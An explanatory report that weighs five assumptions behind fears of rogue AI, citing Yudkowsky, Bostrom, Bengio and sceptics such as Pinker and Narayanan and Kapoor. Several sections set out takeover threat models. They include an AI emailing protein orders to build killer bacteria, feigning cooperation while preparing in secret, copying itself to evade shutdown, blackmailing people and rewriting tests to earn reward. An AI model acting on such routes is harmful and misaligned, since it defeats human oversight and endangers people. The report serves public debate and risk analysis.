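# Five assumptions behind fears of rogue AI: hacking, persuasion, indestructibility, prediction without experiment and spontaneous hostility

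## The five assumptions and where they come from

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, who cannot readily stop it. Playwrights, novelists and film-makers have imagined such machines for about a century. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have also argued that one could wipe out humanity, and governments have begun to take the argument seriously. In a review titled *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace how the idea moved from science fiction into policy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco gathered signatures for a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission,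 repeated that warning to the European Parliament that September.

The scenarios behind such warnings vary, but they tend to share five assumptions: that the AI can break into any networked computer, talk people into anything, survive every attempt to destroy it and predict results without experiments, and that it will turn against people unprompted.

### A takeover in a few steps

All five assumptions appear in a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with at least the full range of human intellectual abilities, would kill everyone. José Luis Ricón's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, quotes the scenario as typical of a class of argument. In the scenario, a very powerful AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make proteins to order and ship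 them back. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they assemble into a microscopic factory. The factory builds artificial bacteria that live on sunlight and common elements from the air. The bacteria multiply, spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in human bloodstreams and kill everyone at a set time. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what such an intelligence could do.

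People might have stopped the system at several points in the story, and at each point an assumption explains why they don't. One of these points is the internet connection. The sketch mentions it in half a sentence, but a nearby passage describes systems that gain unauthorised access to the internet and build a smarter successor on as many machines as they can hack. This report calls that assumption networked hacking.

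The stranger with the beaker could have refused or asked questions. The assumption of persuasion by reasoning appears in Yudkowsky's list of dangerous kinds of system, which includes one "smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery" that needs only some two-way channel to a person.

The sketch also assumes that the AI's proteins will work, though the AI has no laboratory and no failed batches. Engineers normally reach a working device through a long series of failures, which take time and attract attention. Yudkowsky argues elsewhere in the list that nobody could make a million failed attempts at nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), so any system able to build it must apply what it has learned far outside the situations it trained on. *Contra EY*, a reply that appeared about a week later, singled out this premise and asked in its title whether an AGI could destroy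 humanity without trial and error. This premise is called prediction without experiment here.

The assumption of indestructibility is harder to spot because nobody in the story attacks the AI. It comes from Yudkowsky's claim that a sufficiently capable system would soon stop depending on human infrastructure. Once its machines ran on sunlight and air, cutting the power to a data centre would no longer help, and nobody would know there was anything to attack until the machines struck.

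The last assumption concerns why the AI would do any of this. Yudkowsky's sketch describes how a powerful intelligence would kill everyone if it had no wish to avoid doing so, but it gives no further motive. He expects readers to know the case for one already, including instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own continued operation. That argument doesn't involve hatred. But a reader without this background sees a machine that exterminates people who have done nothing to provoke it, as in many films, so the popular form of the assumption is spontaneous hostility.

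### Models, agents and training

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The files are large. Ricón gives the example of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, whose 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes of memory.

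A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software tools and let it act towards a task. The model writes a command, another program runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes the next command. Ricón contrasts agents with oracles, which answer a question and then stop, and adds that turning an oracle into an agent would not be very difficult. Developers who want to see what an agent will do usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

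Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose what to score and may choose badly. If the score for a programming task depends only on whether the software passes its tests, a model can earn a high score by rewriting the tests. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intend. It can be as small as in this example or as large as in Yudkowsky's sketch.

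Finally, a superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AlphaGo, which defeated the world's leading players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it can do nothing else.

### Strong and weak versions

Each of the five assumptions has a strong version, which sets no limit on the power it describes, and a weak version, which claims only enough of that power to be useful. Two people can argue for a long time about whether an AI could "hack anything" before they notice that one means every computer on Earth and the other means a great many.

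| Assumption | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Networked hacking | The AI can break into any computer that has a network connection, whoever defends it. | It can break into enough computers to obtain money, information and computing power. |
| Persuasion by reasoning | It can talk any person into anything. | It can persuade or deceive enough people, often enough, to get the help it needs. |
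| Indestructibility | It survives every attempt to shut it down or destroy it. | It can copy itself or obstruct a shutdown often enough to make stopping it slow, costly or uncertain. |
| Prediction without experiment | It can work out the result of any action or design by thought alone, and its plans succeed at the first attempt. | It needs fewer experiments than people do, and can replace some of them with calculation or simulation. |
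| Spontaneous hostility | It turns against people unprompted, simply because it has become intelligent or self-aware. | Its training or its task sometimes leads it to act against people's wishes, although nobody told it to. |

People have put forward the strong versions of these assumptions. Ricón quotes a 2016 passage by the blogger Scott Alexander in which a superintelligence abandons language and finds a pattern of buzzes and hums that puts any listener into a trance, ready to do whatever it asks. This goes further than persuasion by reasoning because it involves no argument. In a 2022 vignette by Wentworth about prediction, an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a room with a precisely controlled temperature, and a few days later, through a chain of events the AI had foreseen, a civil war breaks out in Brazil.

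How much of each power an AI needs depends on the plan. In Yudkowsky's sketch, it needs one stranger, anywhere in the world, to do a job that looks harmless. A bribe is enough for that, so the weak version of persuasion covers the step. The protein step is far more demanding, because the mixture has to turn into a working factory that nobody has ever built or tested. A scenario can therefore combine a modest claim about one power with an enormous claim about another, and doubting the second is not in itself a reason to doubt the first.

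The strong and weak versions of the hostility assumption differ in cause as well as degree. In the strong version, hostility arises from intelligence itself, while in the weak version it has an ordinary cause, such as a badly chosen score, and need not involve ill will.

### Where the list comes from

The five assumptions condense two bodies of writing, and no single author drew up the list. The older body is fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers revolting and killing most of humanity. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to protect people manipulate them into giving up every activity that carries a risk. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), a telephone network comes alive and interferes with military systems, and its satellites have stopped responding to commands by the time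 anyone decides to shut them down. Hacking, manipulation, indestructibility and hostility were therefore all familiar ideas before anyone had built a capable AI. Flawless foresight is less common in these stories. Čapek's robots, for example, nearly cause their own extinction by killing the people who know how to make robots.

The machine that slips out of control has since become common in political speech as well as in film, according to *Forget the killing machine*, an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. HIIG considers this image misleading, arguing that AI is not a single actor detached from human agency.

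The other source is the literature on superintelligence, which took shape in the 2000s and reached a wide public in 2014 with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It replaced the angry robot with a system that removes people because they are in the way of some goal of its own, and it put much more weight on what a superior mind could work out and plan. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, writes that an AI with internet access could scatter backup copies of itself, raise money through cyberattacks or blackmail, persuade people on a large scale, and exploit weaknesses in society too subtle for humans to anticipate. This short passage contains four of the five assumptions, mostly in weaker versions.

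Academic papers draw on both sources. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of scholarly literature and found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. After removing duplicates and marginal cases, they read 81 peer-reviewed papers closely. Many of these compare machines with humans as rivals. A considerable share tie the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or something similar. One author expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality, which is close to the strong version of spontaneous hostility. Bareis and colleagues found the claims in this literature bold and often unsubstantiated.

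Others have made shorter lists. Ricón observes that authors often assume without argument that an AGI would win a conflict with humanity, and that when they do give reasons, they cite three capabilities: advanced nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement (an AI repeatedly improving itself) and superhuman manipulation. Only manipulation directly matches one of the five assumptions. Developing nanotechnology overnight would require predicting without experiment. Recursive self-improvement explains how a system might become superintelligent, but not what it could then do. Ricón then asks how dangerous an AI would be with none of the three.

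*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers a larger comparison, mapping the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, and another model compared the results and produced a final version. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, and both accepted 196 without reservation. The collection contains 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 are pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers then grouped chains that rely on the same causal story.

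The stories on the pessimistic side are broader than the five assumptions but contain them. In one, told in ten chains by ten speakers, AI systems learn to improve or replicate themselves, evade safeguards and escape containment, which includes both hacking and indestructibility. In another, with six chains, a vastly more intelligent entity can "model, predict, and exploit" less intelligent beings, which combines prediction and persuasion. Two other stories differ on motive. In the most common story of all, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that leave no room for humans. A hostile uprising, as in *Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, appears in only four chains, so among these speakers, at least, it is a minority view even on the pessimistic side.

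The study also suggests why such assumptions need spelling out. About three quarters of the conclusions in the collection rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. Yet causal claims were the largest source of disagreement when Koçak and colleagues paired optimists with pessimists on existential risk and traced where each pair differed. They accounted for 40 per cent of disagreements, followed by forecasts at 26 per cent, present facts at 19 per cent and values at 11 per cent.

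One of their pairs is the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects that a persuasive AI will end up talking to its target's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will block the attack like a spam filter. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee control over a system that modifies itself, partly because it can always store pieces of its code elsewhere. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues studied only the guests of one podcast and did not try to establish who was right.

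### Four abilities and a motive

Four of the assumptions (networked hacking, persuasion by reasoning, indestructibility and prediction without experiment) concern what an AI could do, while spontaneous hostility concerns what it would do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question and explains separately why AI need not be malevolent.

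The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Researchers can test whether an agent is able to break into a network by telling it to try, but a success doesn't show whether it would have done so unasked. To test that, they have to give it some other task and watch what it does when breaking in would help.

A person can accept the four assumptions about AI's abilities and still reject the fifth, that it would become hostile spontaneously. In the podcast collection, eight speakers argue that AI systems are tools without a will of their own and that any catastrophe would begin with the people who use them. Five others argue that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, which never shaped AI. Ricón sets aside the question of motive and gives the imaginary system the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, in order to examine only its abilities.

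Some descriptions of the danger do not separate ability from inclination. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 states that people may lose control of AI systems that develop the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, and that experts differ widely on how likely this is. This description mentions only ability, but a system that can resist shutdown will not do so unless something in its training, task or instructions inclines it to.

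## The case that superior intelligence brings these powers

Writers who come close to accepting the strong versions argue that a large enough advantage in intelligence would bring all four powers (hacking, persuasion, survival and prediction), and they seldom defend each one separately. The most confident are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and Nate Soares, its president. Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a theory of how an AI might take over. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts much of the idea but states it more cautiously.

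The argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, not their strength. Nothing suggests that humans are near the highest possible intelligence, and a mind made of software could also think faster, copy itself and take in more information. Such a mind would find ways to achieve its goals that people could not foresee, so defending against the attacks they did foresee would not be enough.

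*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defines intelligence by the work it does, namely prediction and steering, rather than as book learning or consciousness. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and steering is choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. The stock market predicts within one narrow field, and the chess program Stockfish steers within another.

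A definition like this can make the conclusion true by wording alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin got his way with an army and a secret police, which are not mental abilities. The argument has substance only if intelligence means what a mind can achieve with given resources, and the claim is that enough intelligence makes up for having few resources.

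### Brains, claws and culture

In MIRI's 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines judging the prospects of early humans by their bodies. They had no claws, armour or venom. They could not excrete steel or produce enough body heat to melt metal, and their fingers were far too big to rearrange DNA. Yet their descendants built nuclear weapons and edited genes. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake about AI when they say that intelligence is no match for a gun, or ask where a machine would get money, because human minds invented both guns and money. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* draws a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

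Bostrom attributes humanity's rise to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected in a review of Bostrom's book that a much larger increase had come earlier in the history of animals without any such effect. Katja Grace quotes the review in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), her notes for an online reading group. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not dominate the world, and perhaps a superintelligence would compare to humans in the same way.

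A related objection is that human power comes largely from culture. *Limits to Learning*, an essay on AI's path to dominance, draws on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans succeed more by accumulating knowledge over generations than by individual cleverness. One member of Grace's reading group pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had almost none of today's powers. Another answered that humans had already spread across the planet by then, unlike chimpanzees.

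The cultural explanation is less reassuring than it first appears, because developers train AI systems on an enormous share of what humans have written down. But it does weaken the comparison with gorillas. Our ancestors needed thousands of generations of trial and error to get from stone tools to steel, so their history shows that intelligence can lead to power, but not how quickly or how much power each increase in intelligence would bring.

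### Room above the human level

A second essay called *The Power of Intelligence*, unrelated to Yudkowsky's, examines the assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans. It finds some reason to believe this, since it would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were near the top, but it also stresses that the laws of physics bind any superintelligence. Bengio offers a more specific reason in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), which is that engineers don't face the tight energy limits that evolution did. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while a cluster of 10,000 chips of the kind used to train large models uses around a million.

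How much room there is to outperform humans varies by subject. There is none in noughts and crosses, because any attentive adult can play perfectly, but there is a great deal in chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives the program a rating of about 3,700, against a human record of 2,882. By the standard rating formula, the best human in history could expect about one point from a hundred games, probably from two draws. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay lists cures for cancer and ageing among the promises that sound absurd when someone makes them all at once. The room for improvement in medicine is harder to judge, because a cure has to work in patients as well as in theory.

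Software would have practical advantages over people even without deeper insight. Bengio describes an AI that copies itself to every computer it can reach, with each copy learning from the experience of all the others. Computers can also take in text far faster than people can. Making another copy of a trained model takes as long as copying its files and finding a machine to run them, compared with about 20 years to raise a human adult.

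Faster thinking speeds up only part of research, because experiments still take time. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a three-hour shopping trip in which two hours go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the journey to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. They accept that a civilisation of very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but they consider this a weak limit because they expect such minds to design quicker tests or run many at once.

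### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky argues that people can be confident a superintelligence would succeed even if nobody can foresee how it would act. He calls this idea Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a convincing story about a character much cleverer than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to create, explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not do that, yet they knew that it would choose moves that led towards a win. An observer becomes more confident of the result as a player improves, even though the moves become harder to predict.

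A thought experiment on Arbital shows how this state of mind differs from plain ignorance. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

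A surprising move also means something different from each player. When RandomBlue makes a move you considered unlikely because it looked bad, it has probably blundered. Deep Blue plays a move only if its calculations rate that move above every alternative, including the one you thought best. A surprising move from Deep Blue is therefore evidence that the move is better than you realised, and your chances have got worse. People have separate beliefs about the moves and the result because they cannot trace every line of play to its end, as a perfect reasoner could.

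Yudkowsky made the point earlier, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), using the example of a friend driving a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. This prediction depends on the friend wanting to get there, being able to plan a route and knowing the city.

A reader who commented on the essay saw nothing remarkable in this. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, the reader wrote, you can predict the temperature of a room without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader added that the prediction about Kasparov comes from his record of beating other masters. The thermostat prediction also depends on experience, because a thermostat holds the temperature only if the boiler is powerful enough for the house, and we know that it is because we have seen it work.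 Predicting that a superintelligence would prevail requires similar evidence, but no superintelligence has a record of contests with humanity.

### From the chessboard to the world

The real world gives a clever player many more options than a chessboard does. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess match that are not chess moves, such as bribing the referee, drugging the opponent or switching pieces when nobody is looking. The related entry *rich domain* defines a domain as "rich" if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and cannot use its known rules to put firm limits on what might happen. Domains range from noughts and crosses on paper, the least rich, to the real world, the richest.

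A player may also use facts its opponent doesn't know. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of someone in the 11th century who wants a cooler house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, which depends on physics that nobody had discovered. Similarly, a superintelligence might have plans that people wouldn't recognise as plans even if they saw them. Arbital's working rule is that a superintelligence with a reasonably wide range of actions has at least a one-in-three chance of having such unforeseeable strategies.

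This part of the chess analogy carries over well. People who defend a computer network, a laboratory or a government cannot list every attack, and they shouldn't count on a superintelligence to miss a flaw they can see. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency. If Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary player, the player should doubt their own judgement. Carlsen's moves are efficient relative to that player, but not relative to the chess engine Stockfish, which can find mistakes in them.

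But relative efficiency doesn't establish the strong version of any of these assumptions. Defenders may be unable to find a hole the AI has missed, but it doesn't follow that every computer has a hole. Some defences may be more like noughts and crosses, where the better player can only draw. Similarly, an AI may be unable to predict something exactly even if we can't improve on its prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "more advanced" does not mean omniscient, and that even aliens with thousands of years more science could not work out the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their point is that we could not say in advance whether the aliens' estimate would be too high or too low.

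Chess players also see the whole board, whereas each side in a real conflict lacks information that no amount of thought can supply, such as a randomly chosen password or what was said in a room without a microphone. The best comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares offer for an open world is the stock market, which pools the knowledge of many traders and which few people can beat consistently. But market prices still jump on unexpected news, and a few investors find mistakes in them. Warren Buffett, for example, made 12 billion dollars in six years on one bank. When information is hidden, a superior predictor is hard to outguess but still often wrong.

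Chess players begin with equal forces, but an AI in conflict with humanity would begin with almost nothing, while humanity would have the power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that resources matter, and they measure the gap between two players by how many pieces the stronger must give up to make the game roughly even. Carlsen could give most people a rook and still win, but on this measure there is always some handicap that would make the game even. The essay on Stockfish reports that Komodo, a weaker program, beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 after starting two pawns down. Nobody knows how large an AI's handicap would be in a conflict with humanity, or how large a handicap its intelligence could overcome.

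An AI's blind spots don't guarantee that people are safe from it. The Stockfish essay describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as a clear win for White. Stockfish still beats every human because such positions are rare and it is so much better at everything else. An AI with obvious weaknesses could likewise win a conflict if its opponents could not steer the conflict towards those weaknesses.

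### Bostrom's superpowers

According to Grace's summary, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "superpowers", the abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world.

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for | Closest of the five assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | None; it explains how an AI might acquire the other powers |
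| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Prediction without experiment |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and influencing what people do | Persuasion by reasoning |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Networked hacking, and through it indestructibility |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Prediction without experiment |
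| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | None |

An AI would not need all six superpowers at the start, because it could use one to gain others. An AI that was very good at AI research could improve its own social skills. Participants in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion suggested that an AI could also use superhuman manipulation to get human researchers to help it improve itself, or fund that work through hacking or business. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that comes to do most of the work of improving itself and develops whatever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative and escaping from human control if it has to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to prevent resistance.

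Bostrom's definition of a superpower makes it easier to accept the claim that one superpower leads to others, because most of the difficulty lies in getting the first. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower would already be better at hacking than all the world's security experts and their software put together, so it would be surprising if it could not steal money.

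Some superpowers are also useless for this purpose. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that Google DeepMind trained in under 24 hours without any human games. Its author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together. This skill would satisfy Bostrom's definition of a superpower, but it gives AlphaZero no power outside chess. Other skills are lucrative but may provoke resistance. When one of Grace's readers imagined a trading AI that acquired a large part of the world's wealth, another replied that governments would rather close the stock markets permanently than allow this. Bostrom's scenario therefore needs its period of secrecy, so that the AI can convert one power into the next before anyone reacts.

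### A confident version and a cautious one

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines these ideas in a single forecast. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that current training methods are likely to produce AI systems with strange goals of their own, and that a superintelligence pursuing such goals would destroy humanity even if it bore humanity no malice. Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", considers how a conflict would go.

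Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard calls from easy calls. Lincoln Quirk quotes a passage with two of their examples in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but someone with one ticket will almost certainly lose. Nobody can track each molecule of an ice cube in hot water, but the ice will melt. They argue that the AI's strategy is likewise hard to predict, while its victory is easy to predict. The lottery and ice cube predictions are easy because people know the odds and the physics. The outcome of a war with a superintelligence has to be inferred from the argument about intelligence itself, so a prediction that the AI would win can be no more certain than that argument's weakest step.

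The book also describes how an AI without a body might begin. It could pay people, persuade them or blackmail them with stolen secrets, then hack the systems that run infrastructure and eventually control machinery of its own. As evidence that the first stage is realistic, the book cites Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked its followers for money to hire a server and came to hold more than 50 million dollars in cryptocurrency. The donations came from willing people, so they support the weak version of the persuasion claim but not the strong one.

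The second part of the book is a story. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes its main turn, in which an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will ask the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they are not predicting this plot. According to AI Frontiers, they also suggest in the story that an AI no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" would be enough, because it could make many coordinated copies of itself that work fast and never rest. Unlike the argument about chess, this one relies on numbers and speed, so it would hold even if vastly superhuman insight turned out to be impossible or of little use.

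Bengio starts from the hypothesis that brains are biological machines. If they are, machines can in principle match human intelligence, and a computer that learned as well as a person would generally overtake people because of its memory, bandwidth and ability to copy itself. He concludes that someone could build a superintelligence that pursues goals on its own. If those goals did not reliably include human well-being, it would be what he calls a potentially rogue AI, one that could behave in catastrophically harmful ways.

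He describes two main routes to such a system. The simpler is that someone who wants to kill a great many people builds it deliberately, once the method is widely available. The other is an accident, in which a company or an army gives an AI more autonomy to gain an edge over its rivals, and the AI pursues its goal by harmful means. His example is a system told to fix climate change that designs a virus to reduce the human population. He expects that serious security flaws would let such a system do catastrophic damage, and that it could influence people through language without a robotic body.

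Bengio concedes that a rogue AI may never exist and that one might not cause harm, but he argues for caution anyway. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take the same position in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, calling the possible harm extreme and its likelihood unknown. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should assess a grave risk carefully before taking it, even when nobody can say how probable it is. Bengio's argument requires only a serious chance that a superintelligence would win, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's requires that it would win almost whatever people do. An AI could have that chance without being able to break into every computer or persuade every person.

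## The case that the assumptions treat intelligence as magic

Sceptics object that arguments about superintelligence often use the word "intelligence" in place of an explanation, as when someone asks how an AI would get past a firewall or win over a guard and is told that it would be clever enough to find a way. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published much of his work, criticises this habit using the forum's own concept of a "mysterious answer", an explanation that feels informative but leaves people's expectations unchanged. It argues that "a genuine intelligence advantage" is such an answer, because nobody who hears the phrase can predict anything new about how an AI would behave.

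Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as prediction and steering, which partly answers the complaint. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that anyone can score predictions by checking them against reality. Minds that predict very well will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but minds that steer very well may pursue quite different goals. This gives "intelligence" some testable content. But the definition doesn't specify how much better than people a system would be, or at which tasks, and the strong versions of the assumptions depend on both.

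The charge that these assumptions treat intelligence as magic combines three independent objections: that intelligence is not a single quantity, that ability does not bring power by itself, and that the literature on rogue AI does not examine its premises. All three concern what an AI could do, unlike Yann LeCun's argument that intelligence brings no urge to dominate.

### A single scale of intelligence

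Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, argues in a passage quoted by Ricón that most descriptions of AGI are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. The mystical descriptions give the system an all-knowing power to solve any problem. Pinker prefers to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He adds that no physical system knows its world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap". He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expects "better and better gadgets" rather than an omnipotent superintelligence.

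Ricón accepts Pinker's definition of intelligence as the ability to attain goals, but not his conclusion. By that definition, one system is more general than another if it can attain more goals. People, monkeys and parrots can all learn to do things on request, but people can learn far more. Ricón grants that a specialised system will often beat a general one at its own task, as AlphaFold beats people at working out the shapes of proteins. But a general system could recognise when it needed such a tool and then build or use one, as people do. It also wouldn't have to succeed in every possible environment, only on Earth in the 21st century.

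Ricón gave turning a software description into working code as an example of a task that only humans could do at the time. AI agents now do this routinely, and the models behind them also answer medical and legal questions, so the idea that AI would advance only as a collection of separate gadgets has proved wrong. Pinker's objection to omniscience doesn't depend on that idea, because even a general system lacks information about most of the world.

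*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose writers include Scott Alexander, gives a more playful reply. It cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is hard to define. It is unclear, for example, whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if we go by weight. Yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. In the same way, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

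The parody refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing, but it doesn't show that an AI would surpass people in every respect. A jumbo jet is longer, heavier and more voluminous than a person, whereas an AI could be far better than people at programming and no better at winning a stranger's trust. If a takeover plan requires both skills, the argument that an AI could carry it out needs evidence that the AI would have both.

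### From ability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Like Henrich, they credit humanity's rise to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than biology. In their view, people today are already superintelligent compared with people before technology, because they have enough power to alter the planet's climate, and AI is another tool that adds to human power.

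Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared catastrophe into two steps. AI systems first turn growing capabilities into power, and people then lose control of them. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to ensure that powerful systems will have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent the first step by limiting what AI systems can reach. Under the principle of least privilege, for instance, a program gets access only to the resources its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and auditors examine it before and after release. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would either slow the system down too much or start approving actions without checking them.

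The time needed to learn from the real world is another limit. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because developers could not safely let large numbers of unreliable cars practise on public roads. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone speed up at will. In *titotal on AI risk scepticism*, titotal, a pseudonymous critic of AI doom, argues that many takeover plans would need extensive experiments, which take time, produce mistakes and give people a chance to discover the plan.

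The philosophical version of this objection is that ability doesn't belong to the agent alone. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully and attributes it to an agent together with its context, which may include other agents, language and technology. If the context changes, the agent will generally not perform as well. Ricón, who takes the danger from AI seriously, similarly argues that a data centre running an AGI in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest, and that one in 17th-century London would be severely constrained. He argues that today's world is different because an AI could rent computers almost anonymously and impersonate people in voice and video calls. An AI's dependence on context is therefore reassuring only if that context doesn't help it.

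The AI Futures Project disputes that AI must be slow to learn from real-world experience. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the two decades that self-driving cars took must partly reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from experience. Future systems may need less data than people do. This argument is good for driving but weaker for medicines, because a drug trial lasts as long as the drug takes to act in patients' bodies.

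It also argues that people will hand over access sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures often include mundane uses (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology). In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two figures cover different uses, and neither measures how much an AI could do without a doctor's approval.

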